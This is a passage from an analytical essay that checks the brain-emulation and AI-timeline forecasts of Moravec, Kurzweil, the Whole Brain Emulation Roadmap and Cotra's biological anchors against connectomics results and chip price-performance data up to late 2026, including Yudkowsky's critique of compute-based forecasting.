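The roadmap's printed figure of 10^18 should be 10^19. Correcting it would push the forecast back by about four years on the supercomputer trend and six on the commodity trend. For level 5, the roadmap divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, which gives 10^22, as printed. It classes Moravec's estimate as level 3 and Kurzweil's 1999 estimate as level 4.

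Errors in the brain-compute estimate hardly moved Moravec's or Kurzweil's dates, but the Roadmap's dates depend heavily on the level of emulation. Level 5 needs 10,000 times as much computing as level 4, which delays the printed date by 14 years on the supercomputer trend and by 26 on the commodity trend. At level 5, the commodity trend gives a date 35 years later than the supercomputer trend. Across the levels the workshop favoured, the printed dates run from 2019 to 2087.

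### The error in the supercomputer dates

An appendix to the Roadmap gives the formula for supercomputers:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7).

An MFLOPS is a million FLOPS, so in 2008 a budget of $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOPS. Level 4 needs almost exactly 10^5 times as much. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, reaching that level takes about 18.5 years, which puts the date in 2026 instead of the printed 2019. The printed dates for all four levels fit a machine costing $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom had calibrated the formula on Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that cost about that much, and presumably used its price for a column headed $1 million. The commodity dates do fit $1 million.

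For a "Manhattan project" with a budget of $1 billion, the Roadmap also advised readers to subtract 11.1 years from its supercomputer dates. This subtraction counts a factor of 100 twice. By the Roadmap's formula, $1 billion buys enough computing power for level 5 emulation in about 2030, but subtracting 11.1 years from the printed date gives 2022.

The decade time is questionable too. Sandberg and Bostrom took it from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that doesn't include prices. Newer machines were faster partly because they had more processors, which add to the price, so speed per dollar probably rose more slowly than speed.

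The Roadmap's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation to be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and the recalculated date for level 5 is 2041. On the commodity trend, though, level 5 is possible before 2050 only with a budget of $1 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier than human emulation, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human.

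Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, and thought computers were already powerful enough to emulate a honey bee at a fairly coarse level of detail. If the work went well, they expected computing power and funding for large scanning facilities to be the limits on large emulations. Their milestones included a simulation of a whole organism from general data about its species, a full emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, an emulation of an insect or snail that can learn, and then an emulation of a mouse or rat.

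### The worm

*C. elegans* is a good test of whether computing power was what limited emulation, because emulating the worm takes so little of it. The worm has about 300 neurons and 5,000 chemical synapses. If computing needs grow in proportion to the number of synapses, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for detailed models, a level 5 emulation of the worm takes about 5 × 10^10 FLOPS. At the Roadmap's prices, the hardware for that would have cost between $5,000 and $20,000 in 2008. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, although they had pieced it together from several animals.

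Nobody has yet emulated the worm, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, links a model of the nervous system to a detailed model of the body and can produce basic crawling. Researchers had measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour, so the project filled in the rest from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated nervous system drives the body but receives no sensory feedback from it.

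BAAIWorm, published in 2024, does close that loop, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. It models 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel. Its makers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and set the others by analogy with those five. They adjusted the strengths of the synapses, which they had not measured, until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model comes close to the Roadmap's milestone of an organism simulation but is well short of an emulation, since it leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour.

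Some of the missing knowledge concerns signals that a wiring diagram doesn't show. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and co-workers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the synapses. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. No one has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once.

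### The fruit fly

Fly research has gone much better. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* puts the number of synapses in such a brain at around 10^8. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Later maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. One appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, as reported in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to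 date.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that such a map can predict behaviour. The team simulated 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire map at roughly level 4. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which fade with time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The wiring came from the scan, and software had predicted from the images which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The remaining settings were the same for every neuron. They came from earlier fly studies, except for how strongly each synapse affects the receiving neuron, which the team chose.

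The team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and, using light, in living flies, to see which would make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, while always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

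A control experiment is more convincing than the percentages. With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always triggered the neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron was triggered in only 1 of 100 runs. So the map contains information about how the brain works that is useful even when the simulated neurons are crude and identical.

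The model missed a cell type that probably works by suppressing another inhibitory neuron, because all the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It also missed a cell type that seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues tested only feeding and grooming circuits over short periods, and the model does not learn. It is closest to what the Roadmap calls a partial emulation, a working copy of one neural system built from a scanned brain, but the properties of its neurons are assumptions about flies in general.

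In early 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a brain model controlling a simulated body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a reply that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington posted within weeks. The team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. A realistic walk is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right if the network connecting it to the body has had enough training. Philip Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's model was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

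The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a controller with the fly's wiring diagram as its fixed structure to move a simulated body. It applies even more to the videos of flies playing computer games that followed the release of the male map. According to Mineault, the maker of one video said that the system behind it was overtrained on a single music track and did not work on others.

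A model presented at a neuroscience conference in November 2026 was tested better. 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report on the meeting, says a team including Mason McGill of Janelia linked each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. When the team prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the walking fly turn. This test compares the model's internal activity with the animal's, which is what separates an emulation from a simulation. But machine learning still supplied what the brain map lacks, and no fly model yet meets the Roadmap's milestone of an invertebrate emulation that learns. To test for that, the Roadmap suggested training an animal before scanning it and checking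 whether the copy remembers.

### Mouse and human tissue

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study combining wiring and activity in a mammal. It covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain. The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and imaged them with five electron microscopes for six months at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. This meets the workshop's requirement of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres for level 4 to 6 models. The images show more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have proofread only a subset of the neurons.

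This data could serve as what the Roadmap called a ground truth model, a case where researchers know both structure and activity and can check whether one predicts the other. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network that predicts the activity of these neurons. The network learned from recordings of their responses to videos, so it is a simulation in the Roadmap's sense rather than an emulation of the tissue.

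Scaling up to a whole mouse brain is expensive, mainly because of the proofreading. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Sandberg and Bostrom correctly expected scanning and processing to need a lot of money. But the cost is falling, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tools make proofreading about as cheap as imaging for cubic-millimetre volumes. The largest sample of human tissue is also about a cubic millimetre, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully proofread.

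Simulations the size of a human brain do exist, however, and the first is older than the Roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, which took about seven weeks on 27 ordinary processors to simulate one second. Izhikevich connected the neurons at random because nobody had a wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues report that later studies on large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) have approached human scale with simplified neurons, and they class these studies as feasibility tests. Computers can therefore handle a network of that size, but these simulations meet none of the Roadmap's milestones for emulating an animal, because no one has measured the human wiring they would have to copy.

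### Computing or knowledge

McCarthy's 1976 objection to Moravec also applies to the worm, since nobody has run a faithful emulation of it even slowly on a cheap machine. For small animals, the main obstacle has clearly been a lack of knowledge about how neurons behave.

Hardware still limits the emulation of mammal brains, but the constraint differs from the one Sandberg and Bostrom emphasised. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of simple neurons needs about 10^14 FLOPS, a tenth of what the Roadmap's level 4 figure implies. One GPU can calculate that fast. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they consider holds 288 gigabytes, so the model must be split across several chips that constantly exchange signals. The researchers name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, and regard the shortage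 of data as more fundamental than either. The Roadmap had expected memory to become affordable well before processing power, although it also warned that storage was growing faster than the speed of accessing it.

Sandberg and Bostrom recognized the gap in knowledge. They noted that the worm's neurons still lacked detailed electrical measurements, and they listed how much of a neuron's function a scan can reveal as an open question. They gave a table of dates for the computing, but said only that answering this question would need "a research push", without estimating how long it would take. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because few people have tried. They also report that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, so the choice between levels 4, 5 and 6 is about as unsettled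 as it was at the workshop. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away", which is compatible with the Roadmap's mid-century date.

For the worm, researchers could measure the missing rules directly. Haspel and co-workers proposed in 2023 to stimulate its neurons systematically and record how each one turns inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. In mice, the best recordings cover about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording out of reach for the foreseeable future. Laboratories can image dead tissue without these limits because they can take as long as they need. To emulate a mouse, researchers would therefore need a reliable method of working out how a neuron behaves from its anatomy and chemistry.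 The Roadmap made demonstrating such a method one of its early milestones, and no one has reached it, even in the worm.

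## The forecasts checked against hardware and AI up to December 2026

The hardware forecasts concern only how much computing power a sum of money buys, so checking them does not require the measurements that brain emulation is short of. The research group Epoch AI tracks the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter. A chip runs faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations per second. Dividing by the number of bits shows that $1,000 bought roughly 8.8 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits, 1.75 × 10^14 at 8 bits and 3.5 × 10^14 at 4 bits.

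For earlier dates there are three other sources. One is Moravec's recollections. Another is a series for graphics cards at 32 bits, a precision of about seven decimal digits, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes. The third is the price of Nvidia's V100 chip, about $10,000 in 2020 for 10^14 FLOPS, from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

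The table gives each price in dollars from when the forecast was made, adjusted for inflation. For example, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 at the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Target (operations per second) | Price | Date | What the price bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | About 10^8 in the mid-1980s | 10,000 times short |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | Over 10^13 in 2004, for $6 million | Met early |
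| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | 2030 | 1.3 × 10^14 in 2022 (32-bit) | Met early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | End of 2025: 1.7 × 10^14 (16-bit), 7 × 10^14 (4-bit) | Met |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 1.6 × 10^13 in 2020 (16-bit) | Over 1,000 times short |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | Early 2023: 6 × 10^13 (16-bit), 1.3 × 10^14 (8-bit) | 150 to 300 times short |
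| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2025 | End of 2025: 1.5 × 10^14 (16-bit), 6 × 10^14 (4-bit) | 17 to 70 times short |
| Roadmap, level 3, commodity trend | 10^15 | $1 million | 2023 | 5 × 10^16 in early 2023 (16-bit) | Met early |
| Roadmap, level 4, supercomputer trend, recalculated | 10^18 | $1 million | 2026 | End of 2025: 1.4 × 10^17 (16-bit), 5.5 × 10^17 (4-bit) | 2 to 7 times short |

Moravec's first forecast failed because cheap processors did not proliferate when he expected. He recalls that 1 MIPS still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. His later forecasts were more successful. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10^13 operations per second, six years before his deadline for a $10 million machine of that speed.

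Moravec's 1998 forecast passes partly because of how Epoch AI measures price and speed. Its prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the computer, and its speeds are the peaks on makers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. A buyer also can't spend $1,000 on a fraction of a chip that costs $26,000, as Nvidia's H100 did in 2025. Memory is much further behind. Moravec wanted 100 million megabytes alongside 100 million MIPS, and the largest GPU that Zanichelli and colleagues consider holds about 1/350 of that memory.

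Kurzweil's forecast also fails by his own figures. He told Science Friday that a dollar buys 135 billion calculations per second, and in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he put the figure at half a trillion. At those prices, $1,000 buys between 1.35 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, which is close to Moravec's target but 40 to 150 times short of 2 × 10^16. Both times he added that computing per dollar had grown 75 quadrillion times since 1939, which is consistent only with the half trillion. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's old formula had it doubling every eleven months by now. At 49% a year, $1,000 in 2001 money will buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second in about 2034 at 4-bit precision, or about 2038 at 16-bit precision.

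### The Roadmap's two trends

From the start, graphics chips offered far more computing power per dollar than the Roadmap's commodity trend predicted. A chart that Steven Ponce drew from Epoch AI's data shows the GeForce GTX 280 at about 5 × 10^8 FLOPS per dollar in 2008, more than 200 times what the Roadmap's formula gives for that year, adjusted for inflation. By the end of 2022, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered over 5 × 10^10, about 100 times the formula's figure. Computing power per dollar grew tenfold every seven years over that period, close to the predicted 6.4 years. The forecast's starting point was too low because the Roadmap's price data came from ordinary processors. Sandberg and Bostrom did note that cheap graphics hardware might bring a gain of several orders of magnitude if a brain emulation could run on it.

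The Roadmap's supercomputer trend was too optimistic. Its formula gives about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar for 2020. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the Top500 that year, ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOPS and cost about $1 billion including development, by Carlsmith's figures. After inflation, that is around 35 times fewer FLOPS per dollar than the trend predicted. AI chips at the end of 2025 reach a fifth of the trend at 16 bits, but the Top500 ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which these chips do much more slowly. Actual progress falls between the Roadmap's two trends. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, $1 million in 2007 money will buy the printed level 4 requirement at 16 bits in about 2031, compared with 2026 on the supercomputer trend and 2042 on the other.

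### The uncertain target

These scores take each forecaster's estimate of the brain as given. Carlsmith, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of making such an estimate:

1. The mechanistic method asks how much computing it takes to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. At its simplest, 10^15 synapses each handle about one signal a second, at about one operation per signal, which makes 10^15 FLOPS.
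2. The functional method is Moravec's scaling up from a part of the brain. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also point to higher numbers than Moravec's.
3. The limit method takes the brain's energy budget and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, and derives an upper bound.
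4. The communication method uses the traffic of signals inside the brain as evidence of its capacity. Carlsmith only sketched it.

Joe Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the brain's abilities takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. None of his methods can establish the minimum, since a program may do the brain's work in a way that takes less computation.

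Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *More than MACs* (2025) uses a mean firing rate of 0.7 signals per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, which it describes as a deliberately rough yardstick. The highest figures, 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18, come from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which uses its own model of the brain.

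New biological findings mostly raise the mechanistic estimates. *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* (Halilovic, 2026) reports an experiment in which Attila Losonczy's team recorded from single neurons in mice exploring virtual environments. In an unfamiliar place, some of a neuron's branches changed their activity before the cell body did, which suggests that the branches compute on their own. Like the findings that Dettmers cited, this matters mainly for faithful simulation.

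Errors in estimating the brain's computing power shift the forecast dates by more years than the early forecasters thought. Moravec reckoned that a tenfold error would move his date by a little over three years, but at Epoch AI's rate of hardware progress the shift is 5.8 years. At 16-bit precision, $1,000 bought 10^13 operations per second in 2020, and it should buy 10^15 in about 2032 and 10^17 in about 2043. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore covers more than twenty years of hardware progress, and a forecast can look accurate or far off depending on which figure in the range is used. In 2023, the date Kurzweil forecast, $1,000 of hardware was up to 300 times short of his original target, but the date was nearly perfect for the 10^14 he adopted in 2024. The price forecasts can be checked, but nobody yet knows whether $1,000 buys the equivalent of a brain.

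### Which abilities came first

Kurzweil predicted that machines would match people by 2029, and Moravec that they would match the last human skills by about 2050, so neither forecast is due yet. Progress has been very uneven across skills. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes AI early in the year as handling software tasks that take people hours and coming close to handling tasks that take a full day. By December, AI agents often finished jobs that take a skilled programmer a day or more. Chatbots can pass for people in short typed conversations, but Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a harder test and runs until 2029.

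AI lags in vision and movement. Models still misread pictures that people find easy, and no robot can do the range of manual work that an ordinary person can.

Moravec's landscape of skills was right about much of this. He put theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, and machines did become good at mathematics well before housework. But he also put social interaction on the peaks, and machines learned to hold a conversation long before they could tidy a room. His timetable for robots was less accurate, since it put reasoning last, in the 2030s. Machines probably learned conversation and reasoning earlier than he expected because people had already written down an enormous amount of both, while there is no comparable record of what hands do. Moravec ranked skills by the computing they take and did not account for how many examples machines would have to learn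 from.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for his 2029 prediction. By his account, experts at a Stanford conference on the prediction accepted that such machines would come, but on average expected them to take a hundred years. His date now looks far better than theirs. However, these abilities arrived while $1,000 of hardware was still far slower than he had said they would require, which counts against his reasoning.

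### From running a brain to training one

Moravec's reason for expecting AI to arrive only when machines became cheap no longer holds, because a firm can now train a model and sell its use to millions of people. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. Together those chips can perform about 5 × 10^21 16-bit operations per second, which equals the computing power of 50 million human brains by Moravec's 1998 estimate.

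(The same data give an early check on Kurzweil's argument for 2045. He needed one year's new computers to add 10^26 calculations per second by the early 2030s. The AI chips sold in the whole of 2025 add about 1.5 × 10^22 at 16 bits, over 6,000 times less.)

Moravec foresaw that developers would train programs on large machines and copy the results to small ones. He already treated the growing computer as "a platform to evolve the algorithms" in his 1974 plan. But he never estimated how much computing the training would take, which can be vastly more than the finished program uses. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^19 operations to train and needs about 10^10 to label a picture.

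In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made this the central question. Earlier forecasters had asked when a computer would be fast enough to run the equivalent of a brain. Cotra asked when somebody could afford the total number of operations needed to produce one, the training compute. Alexander sets out her method in an earlier post, *Biological Anchors* (2022). She started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS and multiplied by ten, on the view that human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. At about 10 operations per adjustable setting (parameter), a network running at 10^16 FLOPS has 10^15 parameters. Results from smaller networks then suggested how much training one of that size would need:

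training compute = H × 10^30 operations.

H stands for the horizon, which depends on how long the system must wait to learn whether an action worked. It can see the result of a move in a simple game at once, but may need years to see whether founding a company succeeded. Cotra estimated 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 operations for short, medium and long horizons.

Cotra added three comparisons with biology. A human childhood, at 10^15 FLOPS for 10^9 seconds, comes to 10^24 operations. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history come to about 10^41. Treating the human genome as the thing to be trained gives 10^33. She weighted all six figures by plausibility and projected how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would become more efficient. She estimated a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052, of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial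 Revolution's.

This was an improvement because it estimated the computation needed to obtain the software, which Moravec and Kurzweil had left to researchers or brain scanners. But it also made the answer depend on even less certain numbers, since the estimates for training span seventeen powers of ten.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had repeated the earlier forecasters' mistake. He thought the date of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. In his view, the brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design, which may need more or less, and its requirements will fall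 as they learn.

Yudkowsky's best illustration is about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year computers can first draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks they use computing just as differently. In his view, comparing their computing power seems more sensible only because people know less about how either one turns computing into thought.

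He also appeals to history, less fairly, in the dialogue, where Moravec wrongly predicts AI for 2010. Moravec's 2010 deadline was for a $10 million computer, and in the same book he allowed about forty years, until 2028, for machines to match people.

Alexander quotes Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, as replying to the point about energy that he would be willing to forecast from power consumption if AI had improved steadily as power consumption rose, if machines had reached insect-like abilities using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure existed. AI's progress did seem to have tracked computing power in this way. Karnofsky also doubted that a new method would replace deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as soon as Yudkowsky expected.

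Alexander was less sure. He imagined a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space, and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year when ships grow as large as the Moon. But he was impressed that natural and human designs usually differ in efficiency by only a few powers of ten. He was also drawn to Carl Shulman's argument that researchers find new methods once they have enough computing power to try them. He ended up giving Cotra's report a little weight.

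Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs shows why history can seem to support either side of the debate. A team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern algorithms, or well under a thousandth with modern hardware, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But no affordable amount of hardware would bring the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015, so software mattered more for reaching new levels of play.

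Events since then have favoured Karnofsky on method. AI kept improving as firms spent more on computing, and Alexander finds no change since 2021 large enough to count as the break that Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky had also guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would level off at about the ability of GPT-4. Models have since gone far past GPT-4, but partly because developers, from 2024, also had them use more computing to work through each problem. Their progress is therefore not a clean test of his guess about scaling alone.

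Yudkowsky predicted the date better than Cotra did. He expected AI well before 2050, and Alexander now regards Cotra's median as about twenty years too late. Most of her error came from underestimating the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimates that Alexander cites have efficiency tripling each year. Over six years, efficiency would grow about fivefold at Cotra's rate and about 700-fold at the later rate. John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

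Those figures also show that the brain estimate now has little effect on the forecast. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Alexander reports that training computation has since grown 3.6-fold a year, which would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026. That is 200 times Cotra's figure for a human childhood, yet the models still lack many skills that children have. Including improvements in algorithms, the growth is 10.7-fold a year, which makes the largest runs of 2026 equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms, a seventh of her lowest estimate for a neural network. At that pace, a tenfold error in the brain's computing power moves the forecast by about one year, while her error about algorithms moved it by well over a decade.
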